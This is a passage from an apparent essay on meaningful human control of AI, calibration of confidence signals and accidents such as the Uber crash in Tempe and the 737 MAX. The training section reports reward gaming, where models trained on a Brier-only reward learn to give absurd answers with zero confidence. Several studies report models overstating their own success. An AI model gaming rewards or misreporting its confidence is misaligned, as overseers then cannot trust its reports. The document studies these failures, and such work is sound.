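Tracking and tracing are too abstract for engineers to apply directly. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) translates them into four properties that a design team can work on. The group, which included engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and designers, arrived at the properties through discussion and illustrated them with an automated car and software that scores video job interviews. They regard the properties as necessary but not sufficient for meaningful human control. The last column below is an inference about what uncertainty information could add.

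| Property | What it requires | What uncertainty information could add |
|---|---|---|
| A moral operational design domain | An explicit statement of where the system can operate and where it ought to | A warning that the present case may lie outside it |
| Compatible representations | People and AI agents have matching pictures of the task, their roles and each other's limits | An update to the operator's picture as conditions change |
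| Ability and authority | Responsible people have the skill, information, time and power to intervene | Information, but neither time nor power |
| Links to human decisions | Investigators can find the human decisions behind any outcome, and the people who made them knew they were responsible | A record of what the operator could see when deciding |

Car makers already specify an automated car's operating domain, meaning the roads and weather in which it may drive itself. The moral version of this domain adds the values at stake, such as safety, and the uses that are technically possible but unacceptable. Its boundaries are unclear because people disagree about values, so Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want people, not AI agents, to decide when a system may cross them. This limits what an automatic warning can do. Software might detect that a road is unlike those in its training data,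 but detecting that a use has become unacceptable is much harder.

The property of compatible representations concerns limits most directly. Operators need to take account of what the AI agent cannot do, partly to avoid over-relying on it, and the agent needs to take account of human limits. In the car example, the most dangerous mismatch occurs when the driver believes the car has control while the car's software assigns control to the driver.

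### Control from further away

One objection is that the operator may be the wrong person to inform. Tracing needs only one suitable person, who could be a designer or a commander. Roorda, a writer on military law, has argued that a weapon can remain under control with no operator at the moment of attack if its commander followed a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, when deciding to use it. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, reports Ekelhof's related view that military control is distributed along a chain of decisions rather than concentrated in the person nearest the weapon.

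Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that people can exercise control from a distance, but doubt that following today's procedures is enough. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon, including whether it can comply with the laws of war where it would be used, whether anyone could deactivate it quickly, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. A general may be unable to assess all this even if a procedure requires it.

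When control moves up the chain of command, commanders therefore need information about the system's limits, though not the same information as operators. A commander who launches a weapon in the morning needs to know in which conditions its confidence falls and what it will do then, because the confidence score for a target it finds in the afternoon comes too late to inform the launch. The operator still needs the uncertainty display if the organisation relies on them to stop a bad attack, because they cannot catch errors using information that only their superiors have.

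### Blame without power

An uncertainty display can also leave the operator worse off. Suppose it marks 60 cases an hour as doubtful and each takes three minutes to check. The operator can check only 20 of them. The other 40 go into the log as warnings the operator ignored, and if one of those cases ends in harm, the employer can use the log to blame the operator.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues have this kind of scapegoating in mind when they require ability and authority. They adopt a rule from earlier work on human-machine systems that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. Ability includes having enough time to act, so a car that alerts its driver only at the last second limits the driver's ability to steer to safety, even if the manual says the driver is in charge. By the same rule, our operator can be responsible for at most the 20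 cases they had time to check, and whoever set the workload is responsible for the rest.

Experts seem to share this view. In *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) asked a focus group of five about an operator who fails to step in because of overload. All five took this as a sign that meaningful human control was lacking, even if the operator knew the situation was morally sensitive.

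Time pressure may also stop people from using information they have. In the study *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, healthcare experts worked with software agents to decide which simulated patients should get treatment. They made little use of the agents' explanations during the task, though they called them useful afterwards. Time pressure or too much trust in the agent might explain this. A log would still have shown that the experts had the explanations.

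The rule about ability determines who should be blamed, but a disciplinary panel may not follow it. The system's design would protect operators better. An employer can set the warning threshold so that the system gives only as many warnings as one person can check, and can log the operator's workload alongside the warnings.

An operator with plenty of time may still lack the power to act. A clerk who sees that the hiring software is only 55% sure about an applicant, but cannot change the result, has no control over the decision. Showing uncertainty can therefore be only one part of control. Authority is also not enough if the operator lacks information. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a manager who has the final say on hiring but merely signs off on the software's recommendations. A confidence score might give this manager a reason to look at some of the applications, whereas it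 would only frustrate the clerk. A warning is much more useful if the operator is allowed to act on it, such as by pausing the system or passing the case to a colleague.

### Certain about the wrong thing

A system can also be right about every fact while serving a bad purpose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway for military advantage. They conclude that the weapon is under meaningful human control because it responds to the commander's reasons, even though they are bad, and the attack can be traced to someone who understood what would happen.

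The interview software is a less dramatic example of the same problem. Its developers trained it on interviews with current employees and on those employees' performance reviews. An employer could learn from a score of 95% that an applicant closely resembles people whom managers have rated highly, but not whether those ratings were fair or whether the company should look for more people of the same kind.

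Sometimes the relevant reasons do not settle what to do, even when everyone knows the facts. Kozlovski calls this reasons underdetermination, where neither option is better but the two are not equally good. One of his examples is the choice between a life-saving operation that leaves the patient in severe pain and a shorter life without pain. If a decision aid reported 50% confidence in the operation, a doctor might order more tests. That is the right response when facts are missing, but no test would resolve this choice. Using the same number to express factual doubt and a conflict of values may lead people to look for more evidence when they need to decide.

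Against this objection, meaningful human control was never meant to guarantee good goals. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say explicitly that such control is not enough to make a system morally good. Showing uncertainty still makes a difference in the commander's case, because a commander who saw the warning and went ahead cannot plead ignorance later. This does not help the victims of that attack, but it closes the responsibility gap, which is what the argument was meant to show.

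### Measuring control

If organisations are to require meaningful human control, they need a way to tell whether they have it. Researchers have begun to measure it in simulations, and have had to decide what counts as meaningful human control.

In *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people without medical training to play a doctor in a pandemic. Each participant had three intensive-care beds and six ward beds for each series of 16 patients. After a round on their own, the participants worked with a software agent in three ways: it gave them advice, handled the patients they assigned to it, or handled all the patients according to their instructions.

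The researchers measured three components of control. For subjective control, they used a questionnaire to ask participants how content they were with the decisions about four randomly chosen patients. For normative control, they counted how many decisions complied with ethical guidelines, as judged by a medical expert. For moral control, they checked decisions against values each participant had stated earlier, such as whether age should affect priority.

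Participants felt more engaged, had more control and complied better with the guidelines when the agent advised them or took the patients they gave it. When it handled every patient, they reported a lower moral load, meaning they spent less effort weighing moral principles. An operator's comfort may therefore be a bad sign for control. The measures can also give good results when nobody is in control. Van den Bosch and colleagues acknowledge this for guidelines, which a team can follow by coincidence. Matching a person's values is closer to tracking than to tracing, since software with the right instructions could do it while the person wasn't paying attention.

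Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, focused on tracing. Their 72 participants each supervised two simulated firefighting robots. At each difficult decision, such as whether to send firefighters in to rescue a victim, the robot predicted how morally sensitive the decision was on a scale from zero to six. One robot passed decisions it rated above 3.5 to the participant, and the other passed only those it rated above 5.0. Participants could always overrule this allocation.

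The researchers combined five measures:

- how much control participants felt they had
- how well they answered questions about the situation
- how well they answered questions about the robot's behaviour
- how appropriately they took over decisions or handed them back
- how morally responsible they felt

The overall score equaled the lowest of the five individual scores, on the principle that strength in one part of control cannot make up for weakness in another. The score for understanding the robot was the lowest in 39% of cases, about twice as often as any other score. Only 53% of participants noticed a difference between the robots, although one passed 71% of decisions to them and the other passed 19%.

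This fits the claim that control depends on understanding the system, but it is not strong evidence, because the lowest of the five scores may come from the hardest set of questions. Control scores were higher with the robot that handed more decisions to participants, but this is partly because participants could lose marks for failing to take over a decision only with the other robot. The type of explanation made no detectable difference to the score. However, participants who saw the possible consequences of each option took over more decisions, which suggests that information can prompt people to use their authority. All the explanations included the predicted sensitivity, but none showed how uncertain that prediction was, so we can't tell from this experiment whether showing uncertainty would have helped.

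The experts in the 2024 focus group had already raised doubts about single scores. They saw control as a matter of degree, preferred to look at the separate measures, and warned that a good outcome does not prove that anyone was in control. Two of them also said that missed interventions matter a great deal for control, while unnecessary ones matter little. Unnecessary interventions can matter just as much as missed ones for accuracy. A general warning that makes an operator suspicious of all advice can therefore improve control by these two experts' standard, even when it leads to fewer right decisions.

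## When a confidence signal can improve decisions: a calculation and tests of calibration

Telling operators how sure a system is may be fair to them even if it never prevents an error. To help determine whether it can also prevent errors, researchers can calculate the most that a perfectly sensible operator could gain from a confidence signal. How much of that gain is available depends on how good the signals are, which researchers can also measure without human subjects.

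### A worked example

A decision aid gives 100 recommendations on yes-or-no questions. It labels 50 of them "90% sure", and 45 of these are right. It labels the other 50 "60% sure", and 30 of these are right. An operator working alone would get 83% of the questions right, and would do equally well on both kinds. (The example is invented, although experimenters have given people advice with the same two labels.)

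| What the operator does | Right on the "90%" cases | Right on the "60%" cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Ignores the aid | 41.5 | 41.5 | 83 |
| Accepts the "90%" advice and rejects the "60%" advice | 45 | 20 | 65 |
| Accepts the "90%" advice and judges the other cases alone | 45 | 41.5 | 86.5 |

The last policy does better than either the aid or the operator alone, but it beats the operator by only 3.5 correct decisions in 100. A low-confidence label is a good reason to examine the case, but rejecting the advice because of it is the worst policy. On a yes-or-no question, rejecting advice that is "60% sure" means choosing the other answer, which is right only 40% of the time.

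If the aid is overconfident and its "90%" advice is right only 70% of the time, an operator who keeps following what was the best policy gets 35 + 41.5 = 76.5 cases right, fewer than the 83 they would get with the aid switched off. The screen looks the same as before, so the operator trusts the label and accepts the aid's advice on 50 cases that they would have judged better themselves.

The labels don't have to be exact, because the policy beats working alone as long as the high-confidence advice is right more than 83% of the time. An aid whose "90%" meant 85% would still help slightly. An operator who learned from past records that "90%" meant 70% would ignore the aid, and so do no worse than working alone. Errors in the labels do damage when they mislead the operator about whether the advice is more accurate than their own judgment.

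### When to judge for oneself

The example is a case of a general rule. Let p be the chance that the advice is right, q the operator's own accuracy on cases of that kind, c the cost of judging a case (in time, attention or delay) and L the loss from an error. Accepting the advice costs (1 − p)L on average, while judging costs c + (1 − q)L. Judging is therefore the cheaper option when

c + (1 − q)L < (1 − p)L,

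which simplifies to

p < q − c/L.

The example gave no weight to the time and effort of judging a case, so the threshold was 83%, between the two labels. If that time and effort count a tenth as much as an error, the threshold falls to 73% and the best policy stays the same. If they count three-tenths as much, the threshold falls to 53%, and the operator should accept even the "60%" advice. When an error would be catastrophic, c/L is close to zero, and the operator should judge every case on which they are more likely than the aid to be right.

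The rule treats all errors as equally bad, but for an ambulance dispatcher some are worse than others. It also assumes that the operator is equally sure of all their own judgements. An operator who knows which of their judgements are less reliable could do better by comparing their own confidence with the aid's.

Even so, the rule shows that a useful signal has to be calibrated, because the operator needs to know p at least roughly. The signal also has to separate good advice from bad. An aid that labelled all 100 recommendations "75% sure" would be perfectly calibrated but would give the operator no reason to treat one case differently from another.

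The remaining requirement, easy to overlook because it concerns the person, is that q must be higher than p on the doubtful cases. An operator who is right only 60% of the time on those cases gains nothing by judging them, and cases that are hard for software may well be hard for people. The operator must also judge independently. Suppose that on a random half of the low-confidence cases, our operator anchors on the aid's recommendation and agrees with it. Their accuracy on the low-confidence cases falls from 83% to 71.5%, and their total accuracy falls to about 81%, lower than if they ignored the aid.

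Better AI makes this requirement harder to meet. If the aid were right 99% of the time when it reported high confidence and 90% when it reported low confidence, an operator with 83% accuracy should accept all its answers, and the confidence signal could not improve their decisions. The signal would be useful only if low-confidence cases went to someone who could do better than 90% on them, such as a specialist or a person with a second sensor.

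### Measuring calibration and separation

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort a system's answers into bands by confidence, find the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps according to how many answers each band holds:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in band b and N is the total. For the overconfident aid, whose "90%" advice was right 70% of the time and whose "60%" advice was right 60% of the time, the result is

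(50/100) × |0.90 − 0.70| + (50/100) × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.10.

A score of zero would be perfect. The measure does not show whether the system is overconfident or underconfident. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) also warn in *ConfidenceBench* that the result is sensitive to the choice of bands.

Researchers measure separation with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Confidence unrelated to correctness scores 0.5, and perfect separation scores 1. The well-calibrated aid in the example scores 0.70, which was enough to be useful. The aid that labels everything "75% sure" has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5.

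The Brier score combines several qualities in one number. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, which matters when developers use the score to train models.

### How systems estimate their confidence

Most classifiers already produce numbers that look like probabilities. The network gives each category a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100. These percentages are often too high. Developers can correct them by temperature scaling, which divides every score by the same constant before applying the formula. For example, if two categories score 2 and 0, the first gets 88%, but dividing the scores by 2 lowers that to 73%. Developers choose the constant that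 best fits data they held back from training. With two categories, scaling leaves the order of the cases unchanged, so it can improve calibration but not separation.

Language models compute a probability for each possible next word or fragment of a word. In a multiple-choice test, researchers can read off the probability of "A". They can also show the model an answer, ask whether it is true, and read off the probability of "true". Longer answers are harder to score by their own probability, because it depends on how the answer is worded as well as whether it is true.

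An ensemble is a group of models trained separately for the same task. Disagreement between the models can help distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. If five networks all give a patient a 50% chance of cardiac arrest, their predictions all indicate that the evidence is balanced, so the uncertainty is mostly aleatoric. If some give 95% and others 5%, the average is also about 50%, but the training data was not enough to determine the prediction, so the uncertainty is epistemic.

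Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) say in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* that researchers disagree about how good the estimates from ensembles are. The team made 100 slightly altered copies of each case and recorded the range of probabilities that a model gave the copies. They then checked the results against the right answers, which they already had, and wrote that without those answers the method would be "reckless and naive". Operators at work don't have the right answers, so someone has to check the estimates on past cases for them and keep checking as conditions change.

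Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a list of possible answers. For example, the developers of a model that diagnoses patients from emergency calls might set aside 99 past calls and find that in 90 of them the model gave the true diagnosis a probability of at least 15%. For each new call, the system then lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. If the new calls come from the same mix as the old ones, the list will include the true diagnosis at least 90% of the time. A list of one is reassuring, while a list of four gives the dispatcher a reason to keep asking questions. But the 90% is an average over all calls, so the lists could include the true diagnosis almost always on easy calls and much less often on hard ones.

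One can also ask a language model the same question ten times and count how often its answers agree. This takes ten times as much computing, and it cannot catch a consistent mistake, since a model that has learned a false date may give it every time.

The easiest method is to ask the model how sure it is. This works even when the provider does not reveal the model's internal probabilities, and most recent measurements use it. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out the drawback that "the answer is more text". Models learn from their training data how people express confidence, which differs from how often those people are right. Another option is to look inside the model. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) used small models' internal activity to predict whether the models would complete programming tasks,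 and did better than methods that use only the output. An operator would need the developer to build this in.

### Why estimates fail on unfamiliar inputs

All these estimates depend on the cases that the developers had. Far from those cases, even a simple classifier can be much too confident. For example, a classifier might draw a line between two categories and give each case a score equal to twice its distance from the line. A case one unit from the line gets 88% confidence, and a case five units away gets more than 99.99%. The second figure is reasonable if the training data included many cases that far from the line, but if it included none, the near-certainty comes only from the formula.

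The percentages also have to add up to 100 across the categories the developers chose. If the only categories are fainting and cardiac arrest, the classifier still has to put a call about a stroke into one or the other, and it may do so with high confidence.

The corrections don't solve this. Developers fit temperature scaling to familiar data, and conformal prediction loses its guarantee when new cases come from a different source. The members of an ensemble often disagree about unfamiliar inputs, but they can also make the same mistake, as the seven networks in the hydrogen system did. Kaplan and colleagues describe a more direct approach, in which developers train a network to output an amount of evidence for each category, and to output little where examples are sparse. In tests at the time, it gave much better uncertainty estimates than leading alternatives. But the network still has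 to learn to recognize unfamiliar inputs from data that doesn't contain them.

A confidence of 95% looks the same on the screen whether the case is ordinary or bizarre, so an operator who can see that a case is bizarre should not use that figure as p in the rule.

### What current language models report about their own answers

Measurements of language models go out of date within months, so these results are background. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Their average confidence was 88%, and they were right 79% of the time. Like people, they were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. When they had to guess someone's age at death to within one year, their confidence was 34.2%, but the true chance of being right was 9.6%. The simplest explanation is that difficulty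 affects accuracy more than it affects confidence. This is a problem for operators because the confidence label is most inflated on the cases that most need a second look.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who guesses among four options and always reports 25% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the models did worse than that. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models did not always beat older ones. The worst score, 0.367, belonged to one of Google's most recent models, the small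 Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

Most people's work is very different from answering multiple-choice questions. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested the flagship models of six companies on 41 questions of the kind a junior financial analyst might get. The models had a folder of documents and tools to search it. Each model answered every question three times and rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

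When the folder held only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol rated all 123 of its answers above 90, averaging 98.5, and got 82.9% right. Developers could recalibrate this model by replacing every rating with 83%, but an operator would then see the same number on every answer. Anthropic's Fable 5 did much better. It rated 97 answers at 90 or more, averaging 94.5, and got 94.8% of them right. It rated another 20 in the eighties and got only 65% of those right. An operator who is right 83% of the time could apply the rule directly by accepting the answers rated 90 or more and personally working out the ones rated in the eighties.

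Sánchez then added irrelevant documents to the folder. Fable 5's answers rated 90 or more were now right 88.9% of the time, closer to that operator's threshold but still above it. Across all six models, 72% of the wrong answers in this harder condition had a confidence of 80 or more. The exact share is uncertain because the automatic grader marked some correct answers as wrong, and a provisional correction lowers it to about half. These grading errors probably also make the models look somewhat more overconfident than they were.

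A model can have informative confidence ratings and still answer questions it should decline. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 came first on a test of factual recall but only 15th on how well it avoided wrong answers by declining or admitting ignorance. An operator who sees the model's confidence can set their own threshold for using an answer, rather than having to rely on the model to decline.

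Good results on one task also may not carry over to another. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models judged a writer's age, and for five of them confidence was either unrelated to being right or higher when they were wrong. For three of the models, an organisation that sent only the low-confidence answers to human reviewers would have misdirected its reviewers.

### Agents and long tasks

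Agents, which carry out many steps to complete a task, are harder to calibrate than models that answer a single question. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) points to errors that compound from step to step and to the added uncertainty of outside tools. If each of 20 steps has a 98% chance of being right, and a single mistake ruins the task, the chance of success is only 67%. The confidence score for the current step can therefore be high even when the whole task has a substantial chance of failing.

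In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had coding agents attempt 100 difficult software repairs. They then asked a second agent, built on the same model, how likely each repair was to be correct.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
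| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

A standard correction almost completely fixed the GPT model's calibration, reducing its ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. But this kind of correction does not reorder the cases, so separation stayed close to chance. An operator would learn that about a third of the repairs work, but not which ones. Telling the second agent to look for bugs seemed more promising. For Gemini and Claude, it lowered confidence more on failed repairs than on successful ones, although with only 100 tasks the improvement in separation could be due to chance.

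In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to predict their success on computer tasks from the task descriptions alone. GLM-5.2, a leading model that anyone can download, overestimated its success by 13 to 15 percentage points, and two much smaller models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and one of the small models both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and the small model in none. A confidence display tested on a large model may therefore not work for organisations that run a small one to save money.

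On open research problems, a model's confidence can be useless as a probability but still help people choose what to work on. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick 100 open conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to estimate the chance for each. They excluded 13, mostly because someone had already settled the conjecture or the statement was faulty. The model settled 9 of the other 87, with proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. Settling 9 open conjectures is remarkable, but the model's estimates implied that it would settle about 54.

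| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The ECE was 0.51, which is very poor, but the AUROC was 0.71, about the same as for the well-calibrated aid in the worked example. A mathematician who read "80%" as a probability would be badly misled, but the estimates would still help in deciding where to start, because the 17 conjectures with the highest estimates were three times as likely to be solved as the rest. The AUROC is uncertain because there were only nine successes, several of them on closely related problems. The overconfidence may also be exaggerated, because a model that selects problems by its own estimates tends to select those whose chances it has overestimated.

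Some agents decide for themselves when to go ahead, in effect applying the rule for the operator. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of programming contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates of success, but these were too high, so the models took on too many contracts they could not complete. An agent with this fault would also ask for human help too rarely.

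*CALIBER* (2026) explains that a model's confidence before it starts reasoning estimates whether it can solve this sort of problem, while its confidence afterwards estimates whether this particular answer is right. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) finds that a model's estimates can be reliable at one stage and unreliable at the other. Operators need the earlier estimate when deciding whether to delegate a task and the later one when deciding whether to accept the result.

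### Training and stated confidence

Much of the overconfidence comes from the way developers train chatbots. They start with a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and train it further to follow instructions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared both versions of six open models. The further training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points, but it also raised ECE by 13.1 points, and using the chat format added another 2.7. The models were also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented in the user's message, by an average of 16 to 27 points depending on how the researchers asked. An easy remedy is therefore to present the model's answer as if the user had written it and then ask the model how likely it is to be right.

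Scoring is another cause. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by strengthening whatever earns a reward, has the same flaw if a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), a small model trained this way became more confident and less well calibrated during training.

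In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) changed the reward for a model that states a confidence r along with each answer. They subtracted the Brier score, so a right answer earns 1 − (1 − r)² and a wrong one earns −r². If an answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is highest when r equals p, and its value is then p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true chance of being right.

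Such a reward is easy to get wrong. If developers use the Brier score alone, with no reward for being right, a model can get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out which rewards prevent this trick and shows that models do learn it on real datasets when the reward allows it. Doubling the Brier penalty relative to the reward for being right is enough to allow it. A model with a 30% chance of being right would then average 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or −0.12, for an honest attempt, and zero for a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence.

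Damani and colleagues' reward produced good calibration on the kind of question the model had trained on. ECE was 0.03, against 0.37 for a model trained only to be right, and accuracy was almost the same (62.1% against 63.0%). On six unfamiliar sets of questions, ECE was 0.21 against 0.46, which was an improvement but still far from good. Lee and Lee (*RL-ARC*, 2026) also report that models trained for calibration remain overconfident when the questions change. Organisations should therefore test calibration on their own cases, even if the developer has trained for it.

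Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, applied the idea to a small agent doing simulated household chores, and rewarded its confidence at each step according to whether the whole task succeeded. The agent's expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 without loss of performance. Other tests, on recorded attempts, showed that such results can easily make a model look better than it is. In two of three environments, step number and output length alone predicted success better than the trained confidence did.

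Comparing repeated attempts at the same task showed that the household agent's confidence was lower, from its first step, on tasks it tended to fail. Its confidence was much less able to distinguish which attempts at the same task would succeed. An operator could use such a signal to decide which tasks to do themselves, but could not rely on it to warn them that a delegated task was going wrong.

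## Accidents in which operators were not told what the system did not know

Calibration tests measure how well a system could warn its operator, but they involve no operators. Accident investigators can often reconstruct, to a fraction of a second, what a system's sensors detected, what the operator was shown and what the operator did next. In a car crash in Arizona, two airliner crashes and a series of missile launches in Iraq, the system had, or could easily have had, evidence that something was doubtful, but the operators saw no sign of it. A warning might have saved lives in one of the airliner crashes, where a mechanic was probably the person best placed to use it, but this is less clear in the other cases.

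### A pedestrian in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise the software. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents in the United States, included the software's record of the last seconds before the crash in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

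| Seconds before impact | Category the software gave her | Path it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar, which measures distance with laser light) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating several times | Standing still or moving along the next lane |
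| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains why the predictions were so poor. The software predicted an object's path from its category and past positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the category changed. It assumed that an object of unknown type would stay where it was. As the woman walked towards the car's lane, the software repeatedly treated her as a new object. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

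The changes of category were a usable measure of uncertainty, much like the different answers a language model gives to a repeated question. The software did not use them that way, and the operator, whose tablet showed the route and the car's movement, could not see them. At 1.2 seconds before impact the software detected an emergency, but Uber had programmed it to hold off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator during that second, and an alert sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact.

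The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down six seconds before impact and looked up again about one second before it, so she would probably have missed a visual display of uncertainty. A sound might have worked. Earlier in the trip, an audible alert had signalled that the software was handing back control, and she took control three seconds later. If she had needed three seconds again, an alert 5.2 seconds before impact, when the lidar readings first conflicted with the radar's, would have led her to brake at 2.2 seconds. According to the NTSB's figures, the last moment to brake to a stop was about two seconds before impact. That estimate is cautious, because the car needed about 21 metres to stop from 44 mph and covered that distance in 1.1 seconds at that speed. An alert at 4.2 seconds might therefore just have been early enough. A later one could at best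 have made the impact less severe.

An early alert would have rested on weak evidence. At 5.2 seconds before impact, there was only one disagreement between two sensors, which may well be common in traffic. By 2.7 seconds, the software had changed the object's category several times, a much stronger sign of trouble, but an operator who needed three seconds could no longer respond in time. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. If the software reclassified some object even once per trip, an alert for every change would have sounded about 50,000 times for one fatal crash. The investigators' reports do not give the actual frequency of reclassification, and without it we cannot tell whether operators would still have paid attention to the alerts.

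Automatic braking looks more promising than a warning. Uber's software switched off the Volvo's built-in collision-avoidance system while driving the car, partly because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's walk. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact, too late for someone who needs three seconds to react, and braked at 1.4 seconds. Even if the driver did nothing, the car missed the woman in 17 simulations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British research group's track test with a real car and a dummy also ended in a miss or a much slower impact.

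The operator failed despite having the training and authority to intervene. She had completed a three-week course that covered jaywalkers, had supervised the software on this route 73 times, and could take control by touching the brake or turning the wheel. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and react, without any help from the software. In its statement of cause, it named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's weak oversight of operators as a contributing factor, but did not mention missing information about the software's uncertainty. Uber had gone from two employees per car to one the previous autumn, and supervisors rarely checked video from the driver-facing camera.

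### The Boeing 737 MAX

The uncertainty in the 737 MAX was much simpler to detect. The aircraft has two sensors, one on each side of the nose, that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle of attack gets too high, the wing stalls. Boeing had added a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the angle seemed too high, but it used only one of the sensors. Comparing the two would have shown when the reading was doubtful.

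Boeing included an alert for this, AOA DISAGREE, and meant it to be standard on every aircraft. By mistake, the software activated it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator. According to Aviation Today's *Boeing Knew the AOA Disagree Alert on the 737 MAX Didn’t Work* (2019), about a fifth of buyers had chosen the indicator, and neither of the airlines whose aircraft later crashed had done so. Boeing's engineers found the fault in 2017. The company said in a statement, reproduced in Runway Girl Network's *Press Statement*, that it had judged that the fault did not affect safety, and that a review board agreed in December 2018, after the first crash.

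That crash was Lion Air flight 610, which took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board. A repair shop had miscalibrated the left sensor, which read about 21 degrees higher than the right one from the take-off run onwards. As the nose lifted, the captain's control column began to shake, which is the standard warning of a stall. Within about half a minute of leaving the ground, the first officer called out that the displays on the two sides of the cockpit showed different airspeeds and altitudes. MCAS first pushed the nose down about two minutes into the flight. The captain pulled it back up and MCAS pushed it down again more than 20 times, according to the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. About a minute after the captain handed control to the first officer, the aircraft hit the sea.

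The pilots therefore did see warnings of uncertainty, but none identified the false angle readings that had caused them all by also distorting the calculation of airspeed and altitude. The captain asked for the checklist for unreliable airspeed. The first officer did not find it until more than four minutes after take-off and was still working through it several minutes later. Stopping MCAS required a different checklist, which calls for cutting electrical power to the motor that moves the tail surface.

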